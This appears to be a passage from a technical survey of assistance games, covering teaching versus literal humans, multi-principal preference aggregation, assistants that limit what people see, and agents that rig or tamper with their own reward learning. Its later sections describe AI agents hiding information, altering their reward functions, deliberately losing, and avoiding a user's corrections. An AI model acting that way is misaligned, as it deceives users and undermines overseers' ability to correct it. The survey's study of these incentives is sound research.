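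The players also need the same prior. Suppose the paperclip robot starts out certain that *w* is between 0.4 and 0.6, and expects the person to be an expert. If she makes two staples, it estimates *w* at 0.45 and makes 50 of each, and it makes 50 of each whatever else she does. A person whose *w* is 0.1 therefore loses 31 and can't prevent it.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) gives an example of how much can depend on whether the person teaches. A person and a robot have stacked one toy block on another, and each will add one more. Target A needs two blocks at the side, and target B needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the person wants A one time in five, and the robot knows these odds.

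If she ignores the robot, she always puts her block at the side when she wants A, and half the time when she wants B. A robot that expects this and sees a block at the side raises the probability of A from 0.2 to only 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third. It then puts its own block on top and completes B. She can't get A by putting her block on top either, and it makes no difference how rational the robot thinks she is.

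A teacher would put her block at the side only for A and on top only for B. This costs her nothing, because either position is equally good for B. A robot that expects teaching then knows the target after one block. The pair build the right target this often:

| | She ignores the robot | She teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Robot expects no teaching | 80% | 80% |
| Robot expects teaching | 60% | 100% |

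The worst result comes from a robot that expects teaching and a person who doesn't teach. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, proved that no other combination can do worse in any game with a shared payoff:

1. The robot that expects teaching is the best response to a teacher, so with a teacher it does at least as well as the other robot.
2. The teacher chooses her actions to improve on ignoring the robot that expects no teaching. With that robot, she therefore does at least as well as someone who ignores it.
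3. That robot is the best response to someone who ignores it, so replacing it with one that expects teaching can't help her.

Milli and Dragan then used demonstrations from 60 people on a grid with three colours of tile, each either safe or dangerous. Some people earned points only for their own path. The experimenters told the others that a learner would see their demonstration and could earn them more. As predicted, the robot that expected teaching did worst with people who weren't teaching. But even with people who were trying to teach, it did slightly, though not significantly, worse than the other robot. A standard model of teaching described these people better than a model of people acting for themselves in only 70% of cases. In simulations, that much variation reduced the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching to 90%, still better than the other robot's. The real teachers must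 therefore have differed from the model in other ways too.

In Malik and colleagues' simulated kitchen, the person's behaviour mattered more than the robot's expectations. Averaged over robots with different expectations, the pair made the right dish more than 90% of the time when the person taught the robot, about 70% when she ignored it, and about 40% when she also made random mistakes. This supports Milli and Dragan's suggestion that designers should make robots easier to teach. In a pilot study with 12 people, the robot that expected teaching did better only when there were five possible recipes, though 10 of the 12 preferred it. Participants were told which robot expected to be taught, so the study doesn't show how people would behave without knowing this.

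Lazarski and Fisac still favour robots that expect teaching, because such robots give the person more control. In the block game, the person can get either target from such a robot, while the other robot never builds A. This is a good argument for a robot that someone uses every day, since she has time to learn how it interprets her, but a weaker one for a robot that meets strangers.

### Solving larger games

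Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies if the teacher's best actions are different for every goal and the teacher gives up no reward by teaching. Computing the policies takes time proportional to the number of goals multiplied by the number of actions of each player. The paperclip game meets neither condition, because the teacher gives up 0.02 of reward by teaching at *w* = 0.49, and three actions can't distinguish infinitely many values of *w*.

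Most games need a longer search, and the coordinator's rules make it slow. With four recipes and four choices at each step, the person has 4⁴ = 256 possible rules, which give 1,024 combinations when paired with the robot's four actions. Malik and colleagues noticed that the search can skip the rules. Once we fix how the robot would respond to each of the person's actions, we can calculate her best action for each recipe directly, because she knows everything relevant, so the search has to consider only the robot's four actions. In a small kitchen with three recipes, this cut the time from 395 seconds to 0.11. With four recipes, the old method ran out of memory, while the new one took 0.16 seconds. The new method also works when the person makes Boltzmann-rational mistakes.

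In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) studied a far larger game, in which an assistant helps a person build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, and only the person knows which one she wants. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1 point.

PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, mostly learned to do nothing, because early in training nearly everything the assistant built was wrong. One attempted fix rewarded the assistant only for its own correct blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by preventing the person from acting. In their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts the house and the person's next actions, and a search like the one in the Go program AlphaZero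 uses these predictions to choose the assistant's actions. With the same simulated person, the best PPO assistant built 7% of the house and AssistanceZero built 27%.

They also compared AssistanceZero with two methods based on the way developers train language models. One assistant learned to predict what a person would do next, like a program that autocompletes code. Another started from that assistant and then learned to imitate an expert human helper. All three worked with a simulated person that combined planning with imitation of real players:

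| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Prediction | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Prediction, then imitation | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and an expert human's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. If AssistanceZero built the walls too high and the player removed one block, the assistant removed the rest of the extra layer. Laidlaw and colleagues did not run a full comparison with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's responses, because they thought single moves, such as a step to the left, would be too hard to judge.

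AssistanceZero solves only the assistant's half of the game, because it learns a best response to a fixed model of the person. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, consider both halves. In each of T rounds the person has a preference, which may be new, and acts. The assistant sees her action but not her preference, and responds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success by assistance regret:

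α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward the players earned)

With α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, there are fast algorithms for both players whose regret grows no faster than about T^(3/4). After 10,000 rounds, the average shortfall per round is on the order of a tenth, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the players agree beforehand on a code that lets the person communicate a new policy through her actions, regret grows only as about √T, and the shortfall is on the order of a hundredth.

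The factor 1 − 1/e comes from diminishing returns. The assistant's policy works like a menu with one response for each action the person could take, and she chooses the entry that suits her best. Each new entry adds less value than it would have added to a shorter menu, and for problems of this kind fast algorithms can guarantee about 63% of the best possible value. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no fast algorithm can guarantee a larger share here unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms could solve a large class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard. This limit applies to the worst case, and many actual games may be easier.

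The guarantee requires a lot of the person, who must use an algorithm that plans for both players, follows her half of the plan and changes the plan rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. The assistant also sees the reward after each round, which the robot in the original game doesn't. It is still unknown whether the players can achieve the √T rate without first agreeing on a code.

### Limiting what the person sees

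Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive that RLHF can create, because the assistant's reward depends on what the person wants and not on whether she approves. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) gives a supporting example. An assistant tries to install some software and succeeds half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 if the installation worked and loses 2 if it failed. If she can't see the result, her best choice is not to run it, which earns 0. If the assistant turns on error messages, she runs it only when the installation worked and earns 0.5 on average, so the optimal assistant reveals its failures.

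But even an assistant with exactly the same goals as the person may sometimes gain by showing her less. Emmons and colleagues define an action as interfering with her observations if another action would have the same effects and give her strictly more information. They find three reasons for an assistant to interfere.

The first is to pass on what it knows. Suppose the person asks for a list of available versions of a program, and only the assistant can see which ones are compatible with her computer. If it can't send her a message, its best policy is to hide the incompatible ones. If one of four versions is compatible, she would have to guess from the full list and would be right a quarter of the time. If she knows the assistant's policy, she learns more from the shorter list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the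 assistant's policy, judged as a whole, does not interfere. No single action needs to interfere if the assistant has no private information or can tell her everything it knows.

An assistant may also interfere to find out what she wants. Suppose she cares a lot about whether her jobs run on graphics processors or ordinary ones, and a little about the brand. If she has to choose between two machines with ordinary processors, her choice reveals only which brand she prefers. If the assistant makes one machine look as if it has graphics processors, her choice reveals which type of processor she prefers, which matters for later jobs. She could instead signal that preference through her choice of brand, but only if she and the assistant had agreed on a code. Interference is unnecessary if both can send messages freely. Of the three reasons for interfering, this one is closest to ordinary deception,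 because the display is false.

The third reason is human error. For example, one of two settings for a command is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The full manual shows which is better and by how much, while a summary shows only which is better. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 who reads the manual picks the better setting 73% of the time when it is worth 1 and 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7, for an average of 3.86. If she reads the summary, the better setting has an expected value of 4, and she picks it 98% of the time, for an average of 3.93. So the assistant should show her the summary. However, this depends on the Boltzmann model, in which people make more mistakes when the options are closer in value. A person who always followed the manual's recommendation would lose nothing by reading it.

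Emmons and colleagues also simulated a choice among five products. The person saw one attribute of each product, and the assistant could see the other attribute for some of them. When the assistant had no private information, hiding products only lowered the reward. When it had more private information, it did better by hiding more products. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five, in effect choosing for her.

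A person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities when the assistant interferes with what she sees, although she may be less certain. In practice, she may not know the policy. An assistant with different goals could hide the same items for worse reasons, and she couldn't tell the difference from a single action. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants should disclose when they limit what people see and let people override those limits.

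### Goals that nobody listed

All these games fix the possible values of θ before play begins, so the assistant can't learn a goal outside them, as with Dewey's pool of candidates. But in conversation, people often mention goals that the designer didn't list, and revise them as they go. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proposes open-universe assistance games, in which the assistant keeps a changing set of candidate goals written in ordinary language.

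Their method, GOOD, uses a language model to extract candidate goals from the conversation. The model simulates users with different goals, and the assistant ranks the goals by probabilistic inference. Suppose a shopper says "no chicken, please", and the assistant considers two equally likely goals, a vegetarian dinner and a cheap one. If a simulated vegetarian would say this with probability 0.2 and a simulated bargain hunter with probability 0.02, the probability of the vegetarian goal rises to 0.91. If she later mentions a guest with a nut allergy, the assistant can add a new goal to the set. Ma and colleagues evaluated the method on grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and coding.

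The original game is tractable partly because it reduces to a POMDP. That reduction needs a fixed list of values for θ and a prior that both players know, and with an open set of goals, neither exists at the start. The assistant's probabilities also depend on how well a language model imitates people with unusual goals.

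## One agent acting for several people

Family members who share a robot will not always want the same things from it. In an assistance game with one person, the person and the robot have the same reward function. If an agent has several principals (people on whose behalf it acts), they may not share a reward function, and somebody has to decide what the agent should maximise.

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, give the example of a robot that divides a cake between its owners, Alice and Bob:

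| | Alice's utility | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Alice gets the whole cake | 30 | 0 |
| Each gets half | 20 | 20 |
| Bob gets the whole cake | 0 | 30 |

### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known answer comes from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem with three conditions:

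- Each principal's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The agent's preferences satisfy them too.
- If every principal likes one lottery at least as much as another, so does the agent, and it strictly prefers that lottery if any principal does. This is a version of the Pareto principle.

The agent must then maximise a weighted sum of the principals' utilities, with positive weights. The argument goes roughly as follows:

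1. By the second condition, the agent has a utility function of its own.
2. If Alice and Bob are both indifferent between two lotteries, so is the agent. The value it gives a lottery therefore depends only on Alice's expected utility and Bob's.
3. Mixing two lotteries half and half averages Alice's expected utilities, Bob's and the agent's. The same is true of any other mixture, so the agent's value must be a weighted sum of the other two, plus a constant that doesn't affect its choices.
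4. Anything that helps one person without hurting the other must raise the agent's value, so both weights are positive.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. If Alice's weight is *w* and Bob's is 1 − *w*, giving Alice the whole cake is worth 30*w*, halving it is worth 20, and giving Bob the whole cake is worth 30(1 − *w*). The robot halves the cake if *w* is between 1/3 and 2/3, and otherwise gives it all to the person with the larger weight. As with rival moral theories, the weights are meaningful only once someone has put the utilities on a common scale. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that an agent that only slightly violates the Pareto principle must still maximise something close to a weighted sum.

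The second condition is more doubtful. Suppose nobody can cut the cake. With equal weights, the robot is indifferent between giving it to Alice and giving it to Bob, so the robot must also be indifferent between giving Alice the cake and tossing a coin. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is better because it gives them both a chance.

### When the principals disagree about the facts

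Alice and Bob each value a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. They could tell the robot to give Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from half a cake.

A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of the owners' utilities won't follow this policy, because the colour doesn't affect how it ranks the three divisions. Whatever the weights, at least one owner expects no more than 20. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't apply here, because it assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities.

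Critch and Russell proved a more general result. They call a policy Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for another, where each judges by her own beliefs. A policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if there are starting weights for which, at every step, it takes the action *a* that maximises

w_A × P_A(obs) × E_A[U_A | obs, a] + w_B × P_B(obs) × E_B[U_B | obs, a]

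Here obs is everything the robot has observed so far, P_A(obs) is the probability Alice originally assigned to those observations given the robot's actions, and E_A is an expected value according to her beliefs. The robot uses each principal's own beliefs to judge what is good for her, and gives more weight to the principal who predicted its observations better. If both principals always make the same predictions, the ratio of their weights stays constant, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

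Suppose the starting weights are equal and the cake turns out to be red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake is worth 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, halving it is worth 10, and giving it all to Bob is worth 1.5, so the robot gives it to Alice. If each had been only 60% sure, Alice's weight would have been 1.5 times Bob's, and the robot would have halved the cake. Both would have preferred this, since the bet would have been worth only 18 to each.

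The proof uses a hidden coin. If it lands heads, the world works as Alice believes and the robot should maximise her utility. If it lands tails, the world works as Bob believes and the robot should maximise his. A policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if it is the best policy for some odds on the coin. Everything the robot sees is evidence about how the coin landed, so it updates those odds by Bayes' rule, which changes how much weight it gives each person's utility.

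Differences in patience can shift the weights too. If Alice's discount factor is 0.9 per day and Bob's is 0.5, then after five days her rewards count about 19 times as much relative to his as they did at the start. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) shows that, as a result, a reward that depends only on the present situation can't represent the combined goal.

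### Whether the shift is acceptable

The best reason to accept the shift is that both principals want it in advance. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) adds that people who can't agree on a good policy for a shared machine may build separate machines. If the principals are two countries and the machines are powerful, this could start an arms race.

But Alice and Bob like the bet only because their beliefs contradict each other. Whatever the colour of the cake, the bet produces a total utility of 30, and halving the cake produces 40. Economists call this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. A more worrying case is two men considering a duel. Suppose each values winning at 1, losing at −5, and not fighting at 0. If each is 85% sure he will win, each expects 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.1 from the duel, so both want to fight.

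Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler argue in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* that society needn't endorse such a choice. They would apply the Pareto principle only to choices for which everyone agrees on the relevant probabilities. Society can then average people's probabilities as well as their utilities. If the averaged probabilities gave each man an even chance of winning, the duel would be worth −2 to each, and an agent that followed this rule would not arrange it. But according to *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), people can still agree for contradictory reasons even when they consider the same range of probabilities plausible.

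An agent with one set of beliefs can't follow every unanimous preference among people whose beliefs differ, unless it ignores some of those people. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (Nakamura, 2025) extends this older result to people who consider many probabilities possible but some more plausible than others. The agent can follow every unanimous preference and give everyone some weight only if they all agree on at least one most plausible set of probabilities. If Alice thinks a 60% chance of rain is the most plausible and Bob thinks 61% is, the agent must ignore one of them.

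Over a long time, small differences in prediction can give one principal almost complete control. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and every day Alice thinks rain is 60% likely while Bob thinks it is 50% likely. Each wet day multiplies the ratio of her weight to his by 1.2, and each dry day multiplies it by 0.8. If it rains on 219 days out of 365, her weight is about 1,550 times his by the end of the year. Being slightly better at forecasting rain is no reason for the robot to ignore Bob's preferences about unrelated things, such as meals. With so little weight, Bob may also stop honouring the agreement.

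The result also assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and no longer want to change their own. If Bob expects a green cake because he saw the baker's order, Alice should change her mind instead of betting. A bet over one cake seems harmless if both understand it. If they will share a robot for years, they might do better to agree on a minimum weight for each person, even though this rules out some bets they would both like.

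### Principals who try to steer the agent

In the models so far, the robot knows what its principals want and believe. If it has to learn this from them, they may mislead it. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that watches a demonstration from each of several people and then tries to maximise the sum of their rewards. Each person wants the robot to maximise her own reward instead.

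A common method of inverse reinforcement learning fits one reward function to all the demonstrations together. The robot's behaviour then matches the average demonstration on every feature in the reward function. Suppose a robot divides ten hours a day between cooking and gardening. Alice wants it to cook for two hours and Bob wants it to cook for six. If both demonstrate what they want, the robot cooks for four hours. But if Bob demonstrates ten hours of cooking, the robot cooks for six, as he wanted. If Alice responds by demonstrating no cooking, the robot cooks for five hours, and neither person has demonstrated what they want.

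Fickinger and colleagues show that a computer can find the best distortion quickly, so people can't rely on the calculation being too hard. A robot could avoid the problem if everyone had a strategy that was best whatever the others did. But according to the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s, as *Nonbossy Mechanisms* (2023) summarises it, a voting rule with this property either lets one person decide or allows only two outcomes. Allan Gibbard later extended the result to rules that use chance, which must be random mixtures of these two kinds of rule. Fickinger and colleagues apply this version to demonstrations.

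The theorem assumes that people could have almost any preferences. Suppose instead that three people want two, four and six hours of cooking, and each is less happy the further the robot's cooking time is from her favourite. If the robot follows the middle demonstration, it cooks for four hours, and the third person can't raise that by demonstrating ten. But real preferences are often less orderly. For example, someone might want the robot either to cook a proper meal or not to cook at all.

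Fickinger and colleagues' solution is to have the robot learn from demonstrations that matter to the people giving them. Suppose Carol values curry at 0.5, pasta at 0.4 and soup at 0.1. She and two others vote on what the robot will cook, and the robot breaks ties at random. If the others vote for pasta and soup, a vote for curry produces a three-way tie, which is worth 1/3 to her on average. Voting for pasta gets her 0.4, so lying about her favourite gains her about 0.07. But if she votes by cooking a dish and eating it, she loses 0.1 by choosing pasta over curry. That is more than she gains from the vote, so she does better to be honest.

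In a vote like this one, with three people, three options and utilities that add up to 1, one third of all possible preferences are ones a person could gain by misrepresenting. The share falls to one ninth if her own meal matters to her as much as the robot's, and to zero if the demonstration matters enough. For example, suppose rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M and people care more than M times as much about their own demonstration as about what the robot does. A person then loses more than M by giving a dishonest demonstration, which is more than she could gain from the robot's action.

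Fickinger and colleagues apply this to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. In less than a day, pranksters taught it to write racist messages. The researchers argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such messages would have had consequences for the people writing them.

This remedy is weaker when a robot learns from one day's demonstration and then works for years, because the person has much more to gain from misleading it. Even honest demonstrations can leave out important information. If Alice and Bob each take the whole cake in their demonstrations, the robot doesn't learn that both would be fairly happy with half. Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose a procedure in which people choose repeatedly and get a reward only the first time they pick each option. This encourages them to pick the options in order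 from best to worst, so the robot learns their full rankings.

### Sums, bargains and votes

Even a robot that knows everyone's utilities exactly needs a rule for combining them. Suppose that if Alice and Bob don't agree how to share the cake, she gets nothing and he can buy something worth 15 to him. Four rules give these expected utilities:

| Rule | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Sum with equal weights | 20 | 20 |
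| Nash bargaining solution | 15 | 22.5 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution | 12.9 | 23.6 |
| Each votes for a favourite, with a coin toss to break ties | 15 | 15 |

The Nash solution, which maximises the product of the gains, halves the cake with probability 0.75 and otherwise gives it all to Bob. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both people the same fraction of the most each could gain without leaving the other worse off than with no agreement. Voting for favourites does worst because the votes don't reflect how much both people like half a cake.

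A bargaining solution never leaves anyone worse off than having no agreement, but maximising a weighted sum of utilities can. If Bob's alternative were worth 25, he would refuse the equal-weight result and leave. But bargaining favours people with good alternatives, which they may not deserve and may exaggerate. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, also point out that neither bargaining solution amounts to maximising the expected value of a utility function.

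They prefer to put each person's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 (range normalisation) and then add them with equal weights. In an example from the economist David Pearce, four children get 1,001 toys each under one plan and a fifth child dies. Under the other plan, the four get 1,000 each and the fifth lives. The first plan wins a majority vote. It also has the higher sum if only these two plans set the scale, because one extra toy then counts as much as a life. If the scale also includes outcomes in which the other children die, the first plan scores 4 and the second nearly 5.

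Developers of language models also combine preferences when they train a model on many people's comparisons of its answers. They often fit a single utility to each answer, as if one person had made all the comparisons. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2024) showed that this in effect applies the Borda rule. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If people compare every pair equally often, A wins 60% of its comparisons, B wins 70% and C wins 20%. B therefore gets the highest fitted utility, although a majority prefers A to each of the others. Without C, A would get a higher fitted utility than B.

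Fitting one utility function to everybody can also go wrong when people agree. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that if the utility must be a weighted sum of an answer's features, it can rank an answer above one that everyone prefers. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compare the highest possible average utility with what a training method achieves in the worst case. By this measure, standard training on human feedback can do far worse than Nash learning from human feedback, which chooses answers at random from a mixture that no other mixture would beat in more than half of comparisons. Nash learning avoids fitting one utility function to everybody, but it still relies on comparisons, which don't measure how strongly people feel.

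### A separate agent for each person

If the principals can't agree on a rule, each can have her own agent. But agents that serve their owners faithfully can still produce a result that all the owners dislike. Conitzer and Oesterheld show this with the Traveler's Dilemma game. As an illustration, suppose Alice's robot and Bob's robot each build half of a flood wall, up to 7 metres high. The wall protects both owners only up to the height of its lower half, and each metre of protection is worth 1 to each of them. The owner of the lower half also saves 4 in building costs. If the halves are equally high, each owner saves 2.

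If both robots build to 7 metres, each owner gets 9. But if Alice's robot builds to 6 metres instead, she gets 6 + 4 = 10 and Bob gets 6. Bob's robot then does better by building to 5, Alice's by building to 4, and so on. Whenever the halves are equal, an owner whose half is lowered by a metre loses 1 in protection but saves another 2. In the only Nash equilibrium, neither robot builds anything and each owner gets 2.

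The owners want almost the same thing, and neither robot misunderstands its owner. With more possible heights, the same result can occur when the saving is tiny compared with the value of a full wall. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that typical learning algorithms would reach this equilibrium. A single robot that maximised the sum of the owners' utilities would build the whole wall to 7 metres.

Agents that can make binding agreements could avoid this result, but they might still have to choose between several Pareto-optimal agreements. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split $10, and both get nothing if the second player refuses. Any split can be a Nash equilibrium, since the second player might refuse anything less, and every split is Pareto-optimal if the players care only about their own money. The post *Conceptual problems with utility functions* argues that people settle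 such cases by their sense of fairness. It concludes that human values are partly a way of making decisions, and that a utility function can't fully capture them.

One commenter replies that the utility function can include fairness, which works in some cases. Suppose the second player's utility is her share minus the amount by which the other player's share exceeds it. An offer of $3 is worth 3 − 4 = −1 to her, and an offer of $4 is worth 4 − 2 = 2. If the first player knows this, wants only money and can offer only whole dollars, he offers $4.

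But adding fairness to each agent's utility function doesn't ensure that the agents agree on what is fair. In the cake example, Alice's agent might insist on equal weights and Bob's on the Nash solution. If neither gives way, Alice gets nothing and Bob gets 15, which is worse for both than either proposal. A safe Pareto improvement could make such a failure less harmful, but the agents would have to agree on one first.

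## Agents that can influence what they learn to want

Bob distorted what the family robot learned by showing it more cooking than he wanted. A robot can also distort what it learns, by acting on the people or records it learns from. Suppose the sandwich drone can edit its owner's calendar as well as read it, and today's entry is "home". Delivering the sandwich where he wants it is worth 10 if that is work but only 6 if that is home, because the flight to his home is longer. Delivering it to the wrong place is worth nothing.

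If the drone's goal is to deliver the sandwich where its owner wants it, editing the calendar is useless, because an entry the drone wrote is no evidence of where he wants the sandwich, and flying to work would still be worth nothing. But if its goal is to deliver to the location listed in the calendar at noon, it gets 6 by leaving the entry alone and 10 by changing it to "work". Dewey's value learner can behave either way, depending on how its designers define the probability of each utility function given a history.

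### Rigged and influenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) expresses this difference in two definitions. It treats a learning process as a rule that gives each candidate reward function R a probability, P(R | h), for every complete history h.

A process is *uninfluenceable* if the environment alone determines how likely each reward function is, so that the history matters only as evidence about which environment μ the agent is in:

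P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

A process is *unriggable* if the agent can't shift its result on average. At every point in the history, the average of the reward functions, weighted by the probability that the process will end up with each one, must be the same whatever policy the agent follows from then on. An uninfluenceable process is unriggable because an agent that updates by Bayes' rule can't expect new evidence to move its beliefs in one direction.

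In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and takes the answer as final. Becoming a banker is easier, so the banker reward function yields 10 and the doctor reward function yields 1. Whether the child can rig the answer depends on what the parents would say:

- The parents always agree, and either answer is equally likely. The process is uninfluenceable, because asking either parent reveals the same fact.
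- Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The process is unriggable, because the chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks. But it is influenceable. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", nothing in the environment determines the right career until the child picks a parent.
- The mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor". The process is riggable, and the child in effect chooses its own reward function.

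An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Each colour still has a one-half chance of being the one whose win is rewarded, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the program reverses the rule and then deliberately loses.

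Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. Every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, over a large enough set of environments, that gives the same average reward function after every history and so leads to the same best behaviour. For the independent parents, this counterpart needs some odd goals. If both parents would say "banker", the goal is 1.5 times the banker function minus half the doctor function, and if they would disagree, it is the sum of half of each. After the mother says "banker", these two goals are equally likely and average out to the plain banker function. The equivalence holds for averages and doesn't make the behaviour any better, since a chess program that deliberately loses its games also has a counterpart with a fixed target.

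### Accepting a certain loss

Riggable processes can produce stranger behaviour. Suppose the mother will say "banker", the father will say "doctor", and asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 whatever the child's career turns out to be.

| | Banker reward function | Doctor reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 in both columns. But the child will have the banker function if it asks the mother and the doctor function if it asks the father, so it compares 9 for asking the mother with 1 for asking the father, and asks the mother. It accepts a guaranteed loss of 1 under either reward function to end up with the easier one.

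Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent playing optimally under an unriggable process never does this, and that every riggable process would lead to such a loss under some relabelling of its reward functions. If a riggable process seems harmless, that is because of the particular rewards involved.

In the experiments, a robot on a small grid played the child. Money lay one step north, a stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east, and each step reduced the robot's reward by 0.1. When the mother was certain to say "banker", the robot walked over to ask her before collecting the money, although it could already predict her answer. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the robot asked neither. Without an answer, its reward function stayed at half banker and half doctor, so it could take the money and count it as worth 5.

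They propose that the agent maximise the reward function that the learning process would have produced if the agent had followed some fixed default policy. They illustrate this with three instructions about an envelope. If the agent is told to maximise the reward function that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago, it can't influence its goal. If it is told to maximise whatever reward function the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own. If it is told to maximise the one the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, it can still write in the envelope but gains nothing by doing so.

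On the grid, the default policy was to walk to the mother, so the repaired robot pursued whatever career she would have named. Judged by her answer, the robots earned:

| What the parents would say | Original robot | Repaired robot |
|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer equally likely from each parent, independently | 2.45 | 5.0 |

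In the last case the original robot asked the father because he was nearer, and he disagreed with the mother half the time. The comparison favours the repaired robot because it uses that robot's goal as the correct one. The repair also requires designers to choose the default policy in advance and the agent to predict events that never happened. Armstrong and colleagues warn that any process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, which is awkward because designers often want to correct a goal later.

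### Tracing an incentive to tamper

An agent's design doesn't always make it obvious whether the agent will have a reason to interfere with its own goal. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses causal influence diagrams to look for such reasons. In these diagrams, squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds represent what it maximises, and circles represent everything else. Solid arrows show what can affect what, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it decides.

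An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a path of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a diamond. If every path from the thing to a diamond passes through another of the agent's own decisions, its only reason to influence the thing is to get better information from it. The diagrams can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow shows only that an effect is possible. For an ordinary reinforcement learner that can reach its own reward function, the diagram contains both of these paths:

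action → state of the world → reward

action → stored reward function → reward

Designers want the agent to earn its reward by the upper path only. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the danger with an agent that should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. Its reward function at first wrongly rewards rocks instead, but the user corrects it if the agent passes her. The agent can also step on special tiles that switch the reward for a rock or a diamond between −1 and +1. With two rocks and a diamond, an ordinary reinforcement learner sets both rewards to +1 and pushes all three objects into the goal area, which scores 3 by its altered function and −1 by the intended one.

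One fix, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007, is for the agent to judge every plan by its current reward function. The agent then gains nothing directly by stepping on the tiles. But it must still assume something about how it will act later. If it expects to follow whatever reward function it has later, it has a reason to preserve its current one, so it avoids the user and collects rocks. If it plans as though it would always keep its current reward function, it neither avoids the user nor steps on the tiles, so the user corrects it and it collects the diamond.

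An agent that ignores future corrections is therefore easier to correct, but it doesn't prepare for them. It may push rocks into the goal area and later have to push them out again. It also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents, just as an agent indifferent to shutdown has no reason to repair a broken shutdown button. The argument also assumes that the reward function depends only on the state of the world, and affects the world only through the agent's own actions. The last condition fails if others can read the agent's code, because the agent might change its goal to show them that it will cooperate.

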